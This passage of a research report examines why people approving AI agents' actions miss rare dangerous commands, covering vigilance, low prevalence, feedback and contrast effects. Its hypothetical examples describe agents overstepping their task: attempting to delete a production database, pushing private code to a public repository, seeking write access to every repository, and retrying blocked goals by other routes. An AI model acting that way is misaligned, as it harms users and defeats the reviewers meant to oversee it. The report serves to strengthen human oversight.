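That advice may not apply to reviewing agent actions. The English readers began by recalling too many women, so a break led to extra false alarms. People who approve agent actions seem to refuse too few, so a break that made them more willing to refuse might be worth a few needless delays. No study found so far has tested breaks for people approving agent actions.

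### Later files in a code review

Code review is the established kind of work most similar to checking an agent's output. Developers submit changes as a pull request, a set of edited files that a colleague reviews before the changes are added to the project. Popular review tools list the files alphabetically, so researchers can test whether later files get less attention.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, analyzed 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that later files received fewer comments. Test files tend to come late in the alphabet and attract fewer comments, but the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for whether a file contained tests and for the size of the changes.

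They then asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a code change that spanned five files and contained two planted defects. One was a discount rule that left out customers at a certain membership level. The other was a missing "break" statement, which let the program run on into the wrong instructions. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two file orders, which swapped the defect in the first file with the one in the last.

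| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Unhandled case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Around three quarters of participants thought the position of the defects had not affected whether they found them.

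Reviewers had only five short files to read and could scroll back whenever they liked, so the simplest explanation is that they spent less time on the last file. That fits the opportunity-cost account better than exhaustion, although Fregnan and colleagues also suggest that reviewers' working memory may have filled up.

Across whole projects, a file's position in the review seems to have only a small effect on quality. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as containing a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix in that file. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This measure is crude, since it labels more than half of all files as buggy. Position is also confounded with size, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth.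 Size was more clearly related to attention. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file would receive a comment fell by about 8.7%.

### Fifty prompts

The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers looks more like a learned habit of clicking through prompts than a classic vigilance decrement. It is much steeper than the declines in the field studies. The testers' odds of refusing a dangerous command fell by about three quarters, whereas the English mammography data make a drop of more than about a fifth unlikely, even after 200 cases. The testers could also take as long as they liked over each prompt, and declines tend to be small or absent when people set their own pace.

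People's physical responses also differ. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, note that people in a vigilance task do nothing until they see a signal, so they have no "all clear" response to repeat, whereas people searching through separate items answer every time, and the usual answer can become a habit. Mackworth's participants, who were doing a vigilance task, missed a skip by not pressing a key. An approval gate is more like the search task because the reviewer answers every time, and Anthropic's testers missed a dangerous command by pressing the same key they had been pressing all along.

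Tiredness may still have contributed, and so may a change in the mix of testers, since those who reached the later prompts were probably hastier. Anthropic also reported its result by number of prompts, not by time, so we don't know how long the testers had been working. Fifty prompts take about eight minutes at one every ten seconds, but they could take hours if the agent works in between. An experiment could separate the effect of time from that of the number of prompts by giving one group 50 prompts in ten minutes and another the same 50 over two hours. If the habit of approving is the cause, both groups should get worse by about the same amount, and limiting reviewing hours would help little.

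## Why are rare bad items missed even by fresh reviewers?

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It doesn't depend on tiredness, so even a fresh reviewer can show it.

### From 7% missed to 30%

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers could look at each picture for as long as they liked, whereas Mackworth's skips were over in a moment. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007), who ran a similar experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

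Tiredness does not seem to explain the difference, even though researchers need a long session to show people enough rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) mentions 2,000 pictures in the rare condition and only a few hundred in the common one. But half of Fleck and Mitroff's participants did the rare-target block first, and the order had no systematic effect.

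Chan and Chan found stronger evidence that tiredness doesn't explain the misses. Their participants watched for two kinds of target in the same session and missed the rarer kind more often, although they were equally tired for both. In another experiment, Chan and Chan used a separate test of alertness and found no difference between sessions with many targets and sessions with few.

Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, the result is a warning for agent approval,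 where bad actions come in many kinds. If one action in 200 is bad, a particular kind of bad action, such as a push to a public repository, may be only one in several thousand.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. They added so few that only about 1% of the women whose images the radiologists read had cancer. Each added case went to one of 14 radiologists. Six of the 14 later read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

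| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| In the laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. They did better despite the long sitting, which again counts against tiredness as the cause of the misses.

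The two settings differed in the consequences of a false alarm as well as in prevalence. A false alarm in the clinic would have called a healthy woman back for tests, while one in the laboratory had no consequences. That alone could have made the laboratory readers more willing to flag a case. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real, but this doesn't address the difference in consequences. The fall in false alarms was also too small to be statistically significant.

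Newly trained airport screeners were also better at finding dangerous items when those items were common, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs, and did better on the fourth set, the only one in which these were common.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. But the overall evidence for the low-prevalence effect is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

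### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Caruso and colleagues compared low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%). At low prevalence, people's criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The unit is the standard deviation of people's criteria, not a distance along the scale of suspicion. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could easily be due to chance.

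Shifts in the criterion tended to be larger in smaller studies. Publication bias may explain some of this, in which case the true average is below 1.80. The researchers think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation, and they doubt that missing results would overturn the finding.

Wolfe and Michael Van Wert tested the criterion directly in experiments summarized in Schneier (2010), *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. When 98% of the simulated bags contained a target, people made the opposite error, raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to answer that a bag contained no target both followed prevalence, while their sensitivity stayed the same.

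Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes both the criterion and how long people search before giving up.

Eye-tracking studies show that people search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that people look at fewer objects in each image and their eyes take longer to reach a target. They are also less likely to recognize a target after looking straight at it.

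The evidence for these failures comes from images, but similar failures are plausible at an approval gate. A reviewer who gives up early might see the word "push" and approve it without reading the destination, which is what makes the push dangerous. A reviewer with a strict criterion for flagging actions might read the destination, find it slightly odd, and still approve the push because it is probably fine.

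Habit can also cause misses. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people search for tools and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction possible | Tools missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people who missed a tool had evidently seen it but pressed the usual key too quickly. Almost all corrections (94.4%) reversed a miss. People who could not correct their answers also responded faster just before a miss than just before a hit, by 231 milliseconds on average.

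Habit is only part of the explanation. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people still frequently missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers. Miss rates also stayed fairly high in an experiment, discussed by Fleck and Mitroff, that penalized people for answering too fast. But hasty keypresses are particularly dangerous with agents, because a command may run as soon as the user approves it.

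### The best place for the line

Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimizes the cost of a reviewer's mistakes. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing and that p is the prevalence of bad actions. The reviewer should refuse an action whenever approving it has the higher expected cost. This puts the line where the height of the bad curve, divided by the height of the benign curve, equals

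β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first factor is the odds that an action is benign, so the rarer bad actions are, the stronger the evidence needed to flag one. The second factor reduces the evidence needed when misses are more harmful.

To find the line's position, let x be the distance from the peak of the benign curve. If the two bell curves have the same spread, the ratio of their heights at x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives

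x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the peaks, and the second is the criterion c. The table applies the formula to 10,000 actions.

| d′ | Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Bad actions refused | Benign actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | about 790 |
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | about 5 |
| 2 | 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 84% | about 1,580 |
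| 3 | 1% | 1 | 99 | 49% | about 12 |
| 3 | 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 93% | about 670 |

The reviewer in the second row misses 90 of the 100 bad actions but is still doing the best possible job if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. They make about 95 mistakes in all. A reviewer with the same d′ who kept the line at the midpoint would miss only 16 bad actions but refuse about 1,570 benign ones, for nearly 1,590 mistakes, so scoring reviewers on accuracy would favor the first reviewer.

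Missing rare bad items can be a sensible response to the wrong incentives. A developer immediately loses time to a false alarm, but most of the harm from a leak falls on the company and its customers, perhaps months later. If developers consider only the consequences for themselves, they will flag fewer actions than would be best for everyone else.

If reviewers treat one miss as bad as 100 false alarms, the hit rate returns to 84%, but only about one refusal in 20 is justified. Giving reviewers better information is a preferable remedy, because raising d′ from 2 to 3 catches more bad actions and cuts needless refusals by more than half.

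Anthropic's testers are an example of how rarity and poor sensitivity together can lead to misses. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, their hit rate of 13.6% corresponds to a β of about 3. That would be the best criterion for someone with their low sensitivity who meets one bad command in 50, if a miss were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The testers could therefore have cared a good deal about misses and still approved most of the dangerous commands. The calculation doesn't show whether they actually weighed misses against false alarms.

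People don't follow the formula closely. Calculated from the rates that Evans and colleagues report, the radiologists' β was about 0.6 in the laboratory and 1.2 in the clinic. If they had weighed misses against false alarms the same way in both settings, β should have been 99 times as large in the clinic. They probably gave misses much more weight when they thought the patients were real, but people may also adjust too little to rarity.

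Changing what people gain or lose can help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately under unequal rewards than under equal ones. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

### When people start seeing more bad items

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reported the reverse of the low-prevalence effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

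People widened their idea of "blue" as blue dots became rare, an effect Levari and colleagues call prevalence-induced concept change. Telling people in advance that blue dots would become less common did not prevent it. Neither did asking them to be consistent, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. The effect was about the same whether blue dots became rare gradually or all at once.

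The last of the seven experiments most resembles approving an agent's actions. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 short research proposals. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants. By the end, these participants rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than they had at the beginning. Participants for whom the mix stayed the same did not change their rejection rate.

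If people who approve agent actions behaved like this, they would refuse more borderline actions when bad ones were rare. They would catch more of the subtle bad actions and raise more false alarms. A developer who had not seen a bad action for weeks would become stricter, whereas the search experiments predict that the developer would become more lenient.

### Why feedback matters

The direction of the shift depends partly on whether people find out if their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed results from 51 people. Each person did the task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback,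 and looser when they didn't. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people monitor. Without feedback, people can notice only how often they press each key. When blue dots become rare, they keep answering "not blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate by calling more dots blue. With feedback, they can also see their mistakes. Once most dots are purple, more of the mistakes are false alarms, so people try to avoid false alarms.

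People who did the feedback version first kept their stricter criterion after the feedback stopped, and in the shape experiment they showed no widening. They also missed some unambiguous targets.

In other tasks, people who get feedback also become stricter about what they call bad, but people without feedback widen the category less reliably. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), Wolfe had online volunteers judge pictures of skin lesions. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) tested novices and experts on images of blood cells, some of them cancerous. The table compares these results with the fingerprint examiner results that Lyu and colleagues cite and with the average from the meta-analysis.

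| Task | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Colors and shapes | stricter | looser |
| Skin lesions | stricter | slightly looser, not statistically significant |
| Blood cells | stricter | no significant change |
| Fingerprints | stricter | no change |
| Visual search, average of many studies | much stricter | stricter, but less so |

For visual search, Caruso and colleagues estimate that feedback after every answer increases the shift toward strictness by 0.97 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). The average shift across all the studies was 1.80, so people without feedback must typically have become stricter too, by very roughly 0.8 or more. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their participants still missed 31% of the rarest tools when they could not correct their answers. However, Fleck and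 Mitroff had told participants how common the tools would be, so participants did not have to work this out themselves.

The kind of task probably matters as well. Someone judging whether a dot is blue has to decide for themselves where blue ends, whereas someone searching a bag for a gun knows what a gun is but has to find it. Approving agent actions involves both kinds of work. A reviewer can look up whether a repository is public, but has to judge whether the agent has strayed too far from its task. When bad actions are rare, reviewers could therefore become less likely to check whether a repository is public and more likely to object to small departures from the task.

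### What approvers learn about their mistakes

People who approve agent actions tend to find out about their mistaken refusals sooner than their mistaken approvals. When a user refuses a harmless action, the agent may explain why the action was needed, try a clumsier route or stop, and the user soon learns that the refusal was unnecessary. Approving a harmful action often has no visible effect. For example, if an agent puts private code in a public repository, the user may not know until somebody finds it there.

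A queue reviewer is in a similar position. If the reviewer blocks an action, the person whose agent can't proceed has a reason to complain, but an approved action attracts attention only if someone traces harm back to it. Some approvals cause immediate, obvious harm, such as a deleted database, but these misses are the easiest to notice, and a reviewer can learn little from them about the others.

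Regular feedback on every decision isn't possible in real security work. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper on security professionals who check identity documents, points out that if anyone already knew the right answer, nobody would need the human screener.

None of the experiments above tested this mix of feedback, in which people hear about false alarms but seldom about misses. Lyu and colleagues list delayed and incomplete feedback among the topics that still need testing. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from feedback given only at the end of a block of trials, but their six estimates of that effect all came from one publication.

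If people become stricter about what they flag because the mistakes they notice are mostly false alarms, lopsided feedback should have the same effect, and perhaps a stronger one. Users who never hear about their misses have no reason to think they approve too much. This is an argument by analogy, but it fits the high approval rates and the low catch rate among Anthropic's testers better than a widening idea of harm does. Those figures can't confirm the explanation, because they would look much the same if people had stopped reading the prompts.

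Training could make reviewers more likely to miss bad actions if it uses a realistic stream of mostly harmless ones and tells them whether each answer was right. In Wolfe's skin-lesion experiment, a block of rare targets with feedback made people less willing to report a target in the next block. Several researchers have tried to reduce misses by doing the opposite, giving people a short block of common targets with feedback.

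Queue reviewers are most likely to widen their idea of a bad action when they judge matters of degree and rarely get feedback. Suppose a company improves its agent so that it oversteps half as often. The reviewers might start to refuse borderline actions that they used to approve, so the refusal rate might barely change. A manager who saw that rate would conclude that the agent had not improved. Having the reviewers judge old borderline actions again would show whether their standard had changed.

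## Does a flagrant violation make the next item look milder?

A flagrant violation can make the next item look milder, at least when people are judging how bad or good each item is. Students gave lighter sentences for a robbery after judging more serious crimes, and interviewers rate a candidate more highly after seeing a weak one. But a single severe case doesn't always have this effect, and no study found so far has tested for it in people approving agent actions.

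Suppose the developer has just refused the coding agent's command to delete the production database. The agent then asks for write access to all of the company's repositories, although the bug it is fixing is in only one. The developer might well have asked why it needed so much access if the request had come after a morning of test runs, but it may seem almost modest after the attempted deletion.

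### One robbery, two sets of sentences

Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, gave 152 students short descriptions of five crimes, one at a time. For each crime, the students chose one of seven prison sentences, spaced evenly across the range Spanish law allows. Half the students first judged four relatively severe offenses, including negligent homicide, while the other half judged four milder ones, including threatening behavior and a road safety offense. Everyone then judged the same violent robbery, for which the sentences ranged from 12 to 36 months.

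Students who had judged the severe offenses were more likely to sentence the robber to 12 or 16 months and less likely to sentence him to 32 or 36. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the sentences in between.

The result also counts against anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate toward a number one has just considered. The severe group had been choosing among terms of up to five years, while the mild group had never gone above two. Anchoring would have made the severe group harsher on the robber, but they were more lenient. Rodríguez and Blanco suggest that anchoring is more likely when people combine several pieces of information into one judgment, and that contrast is more likely when they judge each item separately, as they do at an approval gate.

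The sentencing ranges may explain part of the effect. The students could see on the page that the maximum sentence for the robbery was lower than for any offense the severe group had judged and higher than for any the mild group had judged, so they may have been comparing penalties as well as acts. Permission prompts seldom include an official measure of severity, although a risk score on each request would be one.

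People judge penalties by comparison. In *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, Aldrovandi, Wood and Brown (2013) found that people judged the same sentence about four times stricter when it was the second longest under consideration than when it was the fifth longest.

In another of their studies, people judged the seriousness of their own illegal software downloads by how they thought they ranked relative to others, and the amount they actually downloaded did not predict their answers. They were usually wrong about their rank, believing on average that 84% of people downloaded more than they did. Similarly, a reviewer who has read many stories about agents deleting databases may overestimate how often agents do such things, and so treat a moderate overstep as normal.

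### Is one severe item enough?

The students in the sentencing experiment saw four severe offenses in a row, which would be very unusual in a queue where one action in 200 is bad. The evidence is mixed on whether a single severe item makes the next one look milder.

The psychologists Pepitone and DiNubile reported contrast in judgments of crime severity in 1976. Johnson's master's thesis, *Effect of the Severity of Crime, Attractiveness of the Defendant* (1977), looked for it with just one earlier case and found none. In the experiment, 128 female students judged an assault or a murder and then a second case. They judged an assault no less serious after a murder than after another assault. The students were spread over 16 combinations of crime, defendant and order, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It is still the closest of these experiments to the case of the developer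 and the database.

In *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards* (Brewer and Chapman, 2003), students rated either two or eight health hazards that were extreme in likelihood or controllability, then eight moderate ones, such as catching the flu. Contrast appeared only after eight extreme hazards, and only in ratings of the first moderate one. The effect was small, with a correlation of 0.18. The number of extreme hazards may not fully explain the difference, because students also rated the low hazards as less extreme in the shorter list.

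An attempt to wipe a company's database is more vivid than a line in a questionnaire, so a single attempt might be enough to make the next action look milder. Brewer and Chapman note that single items have produced contrast in other experiments, typically as part of a richly detailed story. But if the effect lasts for only one item, a harmless action between the violation and the next questionable action could end it.

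Contrast also disappeared when students rated the extreme hazards for likelihood and the moderate ones for controllability, or the reverse. At an approval gate, a developer might judge whether the deletion will destroy anything, then whether the next request needs so much access. Because these are different qualities, the deletion may have little influence on the second judgment.

The effect seems more reliable when severe items appear often. Brewer and Chapman describe a 1978 experiment in which Herbert Marsh and Allen Parducci had people rate the morality of 27 behaviors mixed with 29 others. People rated the 27 as more moral when the others were bad than when they were good. About half the items on the list were extreme, so people had usually seen one shortly before each rating.

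### Range and rank

Parducci's range-frequency theory explains contrast by the way people place an item among the others they have in mind. As Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, sets it out, the judgment J of an item is

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position in the range, calculated as its distance above the lowest item divided by the distance from the lowest item to the highest. F is its rank, defined here as the share of the other items that lie below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much R and F each count.

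Suppose severity is measured from 0 to 100, and a test run is 5, installing a package is 10, the request for access to every repository is 40, and the attempted deletion is 95. With w = 0.5, the request gets very different scores in two short sequences of actions.

| | After routine work | After the attempted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Other actions | 5, 5, 10, 10 | 5, 5, 10, 95 |
| Range position of the request | 35/35 = 1.00 | 35/90 = 0.39 |
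| Rank of the request | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Judged severity | 1.00 | 0.57 |

A reviewer who refuses anything scoring above 0.8 would refuse the request in the first run and approve the same request in the second.

Most of the drop comes from the range. In a longer queue, with 100 harmless actions between 5 and 10 and one attempted deletion, the request would outrank all but one of the other actions, so its rank would be 0.99. Its range position would still be 0.39, and its judged severity would be 0.69. On this theory, one extreme item can stretch the scale for a whole day if the reviewer still remembers it. The formula doesn't include the order of items, so it can't predict how long the reviewer will remember it.

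Stretching the scale also moves ordinary and questionable actions closer together. Installing a package and asking for access to everything are 0.86 apart in range position before the attempted deletion and 0.33 apart afterward. If the reviewer's judgments stay as noisy as before, contrast would lower d′ as well as make the reviewer more lenient.

Parducci found that the theory fits ratings of lifted weights, the sizes of squares, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of faces. In one experiment, people turned over cards to win small sums of money and rated how satisfied they were with each win. Each person's wins averaged 14 cents. The average rating was 4.5 out of 7 when the prizes ran from 1 to 21 cents and most were near the top, but 3.4 when they ran from 7 to 27 cents and most were near the bottom. With w = 0.5, the theory predicted 4.5 and 3.5.

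The theory also predicts that raising half of the 21-cent prizes to 30 cents would reduce average satisfaction from 4.5 to 4.0, because the wider range would lower the rating of every smaller prize. By the same reasoning, a flagrant action would make lesser violations look milder.

Some rival theories use rank alone and make a quite different prediction for a long queue. Under these theories, one attempted deletion among 100 harmless actions would lower the request's score from 1.00 to 0.99, unless the reviewer compared the request with only the last few actions. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* tested six theories by asking people how satisfied they would be with a salary, given what others doing the same work earned. Changing the distribution of the other salaries ruled out four theories, leaving range-frequency theory and decision by sampling, which uses only rank. But changing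 the highest and lowest salaries also shifted people's ratings in ways that decision by sampling could not explain. The range therefore seems to matter, at least for salaries that people see together. These results don't show whether a reviewer keeps the morning's worst action in mind as the top of the scale.

### From ratings to decisions

A change in ratings need not mean a change in decisions. Brewer and Chapman suggest that the extreme items in the morality experiment led people to redefine the rating scale. People may save "very, very bad" for the worst act they have read about without thinking any better of the others. Someone approving agent actions chooses only between allowing and refusing, so they have no scale to redefine. They may also be applying a fixed rule such as "private code stays private".

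Interviewers make the same kind of yes-or-no choice, but with more at stake than students filling in a questionnaire. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024) studied about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and about 8,000 at a consulting company. Chance largely determined which candidates an interviewer saw and in what order, and interviewers had no quota to fill.

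| | Study grant | Consulting company |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews in a sequence | 12 | 3 |
| Fall in the chance of a "yes" after a candidate who got one | about 15% | about 40% |
| Influence of the previous candidate's quality, relative to the candidate's own | about 25% | about 45% |

In the grant interviews, the previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate in the sequence. In the final decisions, an applicant's chance of a grant or a job also fell by about 20% when one of the two previous candidates had received a "yes".

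Besides contrast, another possible explanation is the gambler's fallacy. Interviewers might believe that a good candidate is unlikely to follow another good one. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that simple versions of this explanation did not fit the data. They prefer an explanation based on memory, in which interviewers compare each candidate with the earlier ones who come to mind most easily, usually the most recent and most similar.

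The previous vote had about half as much influence when at least an hour separated two grant interviews, and close to none when a night did. Its influence was stronger when the two candidates had more in common, such as gender or field of study. The influence also weakened over a sequence of interviews, from about 10 percentage points in the second and third to about 3 in the last few.

If reviewers of agent actions behave in the same way, contrast should be weak late in a queue of 200 items, when the reviewer has many other actions to compare with. It should be strongest when an agent whose action has just been refused tries another route to the same goal, because the new attempt comes moments later from the same agent and resembles the refused one. The effect should be smaller in a shared queue, where the next item often comes from an unrelated project.

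Interviewers who had taken part in many earlier rounds were as strongly influenced by the previous candidate as newcomers were. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, instead expect people who know more about a task to be less biased by the order of items, because they depend less on the current sequence to judge what is normal. The grant program also gave interviewers information to counter the effect, but this didn't work. So a security engineer with years of practice might be just as susceptible as the students.

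Speed daters also make real yes-or-no decisions. In *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, Bhargava and Fisman (2014) found that people were less likely to want to see someone again if the previous partner had been attractive. Only recent partners mattered, and the effect came almost entirely from men. It was strongest for moderately attractive partners and faded somewhat as people gained experience. In a dating-profile experiment described in Scientific American, a nice but unattractive person seemed much more appealing after someone who came across as uncaring.

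The larger effect for moderately attractive partners suggests that contrast would most affect judgments of borderline agent actions. An example is a request for more access than the task needs, which is a matter of degree, so an earlier flagrant violation could more easily change how a reviewer judges it. Anyone who understands a push of private code to a public repository should still find it unacceptable, whatever came before.

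These field studies don't settle what happens after a flagrant action. The grant candidates were all strong students who had passed an earlier selection, so none stood out from the rest as much as an attempt to wipe a database would stand out from routine agent actions. Studies of some other decisions have found the opposite effect, with judgments moving toward the previous item.

### Standing out to someone who isn't looking

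Contrast should also help reviewers by making a mild violation look worse when it follows harmless actions. This is why the request for access to every repository scored 1.00 after routine work. Contrast may also partly explain the ethics-board experiment by Levari and colleagues, where people rejected more of the ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones had become rare.

Anthropic's testers should have had the same advantage, because after a run of ordinary prompts the dangerous command would have been at or near the top in both range and rank. Yet most of them approved it, and they did worse as sessions went on. Range-frequency theory cannot explain that decline, because seeing more harmless prompts would have left the dangerous command at the top of the scale.

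The theory predicts how bad an item will seem to someone who evaluates it. In the sentencing, hazard and money experiments, people had to rate every item, and an interviewer can't skip a candidate. None of these studies tested whether people would notice a violation if they were free to click past it. At an approval gate, the chance of refusing a bad action is roughly the chance that the reviewer reads it properly, multiplied by the chance that they then refuse it.

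Suppose the developer properly reads 20% of prompts and, when they read the request for access to every repository, would refuse it 70% of the time. They would stop it 14% of the time overall. Now suppose the attempted deletion makes the request look milder, so that the 70% falls to 50%, but also scares the developer into properly reading 60% of later prompts. They would then stop the request 30% of the time, more than twice as often, even though contrast had made them more lenient toward what they read. If the scare did not change how much they read, they would stop it only 10% of the time. An experiment that recorded only refusals could therefore miss a real contrast effect. It would also need to measure whether people had read the request, for example by asking them afterward what it would have allowed the agent to do.

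## Can a flagrant violation make the reviewer stricter?

People in several professions become stricter or more watchful after a bad case. Restaurant inspectors cite more violations after visiting a dirty kitchen, and judges give longer sentences after sentencing a murderer. This carry-over is the opposite of the contrast that students and interviewers show. Someone approving an agent's actions is somewhat more likely to show carry-over than contrast, mainly because a flagrant action gives them a reason to start reading.

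### Restaurant inspectors

Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analyzed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Each extra violation an inspector cited at one establishment raised the number cited at the next by 1.51%. At that rate, an inspector coming from a kitchen with ten violations would cite about 16% more than one coming from a kitchen with none. Inspectors cited an average of 2.4 violations per inspection, so the difference is less than half a violation.

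Inspectors also cited 8% more violations at their next inspection after visiting a place that had clearly worsened, meaning it had at least two more violations than at its last inspection. Visiting a place that had clearly improved made no detectable difference to the next inspection.

Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so strict inspectors and dirty neighborhoods can't explain the result. Temporary changes in an inspector's strictness are harder to rule out. An inspector going through a strict spell would cite more violations at one place and at the next, even if the first visit had no influence on the second. But such spells should produce the same pattern after improvements as after declines, and the patterns differed, which is some evidence against this explanation.

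The inspectors' extra citations could come from closer attention or from a looser criterion for what to cite. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors cite only real violations, since they need evidence for each one, and the inspectors they interviewed agreed. On that assumption, every extra citation is a hit. But inspectors can still choose whether to cite a trivial fault they have noticed, so their criterion may also have changed. Inspectors spent hardly any longer on site after a bad kitchen. The increase came mostly from citing more violations per hour, which fits either explanation.

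The same data show that inspectors became more lenient as the day went on. Each successive inspection in a day yielded 3.15% fewer citations, so about two extra violations at the previous establishment would offset the effect of one more inspection. Inspections that threatened to run past the inspector's usual finishing time yielded about 5% fewer citations. Ibanez and Toffel's later analysis, *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, found this end-of-day drop only among the less serious violations. Inspectors who want to go home seem to skip minor violations, much as the opportunity-cost theories of vigilance would predict.

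The supplement belongs to the version published in 2020, which reports a slightly larger effect of about 1.7% for each violation at the previous establishment. Violations two establishments back still had an effect of about 1%, and there was weak evidence of an effect from three back. The last inspection of one day influenced the first inspection of the next day nearly as much as an inspection influenced the one right after it on the same day.

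The published paper *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* uses a model to estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the carry-over doubled and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. Nobody has tested this. Doubling the carry-over would be like having every inspector arrive from a place with twice as many violations. Rescheduling inspections can't do that, because it only changes which establishment follows a bad one. The schedule effects are a more realistic target, and removing them would increase detected violations by 4% to 5%, according to the 2017 estimates.

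### After sentencing a murderer

The restaurant inspectors' previous case was usually a little better or worse than average, but a murder is closer to a flagrant violation. *Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) examined 117,915 felony sentences that 56 judges handed down in Cook County, Illinois, between 2011 and 2022. In the ten days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, judges gave other defendants sentences 97 days longer, or 13% of the average sentence.

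Comparing a judge's sentences before and after the murder case would not be enough, because sentences might have been rising throughout the courthouse. Srinivasan therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. It has three steps:

- For each murder sentence, Srinivasan collected the judge's other sentences from before and after it. The comparison group was judges in the same courthouse who sentenced no first-degree murderer during that time.
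- A statistical model predicted the length of every sentence from the class of felony, the defendant's age, race and gender, the judge, and the place and period.
- Srinivasan then compared how far the two groups' actual sentences departed from the predictions, before and after the murder sentence.

Before the murder sentence, the groups' sentences differed by fewer than five days. The gap widened immediately afterward and then shrank, averaging 37 days of sentence length over the next 90 days. Srinivasan excluded the murderer's other charges and any co-defendants, so the people who received the longer sentences had no connection to the murder.

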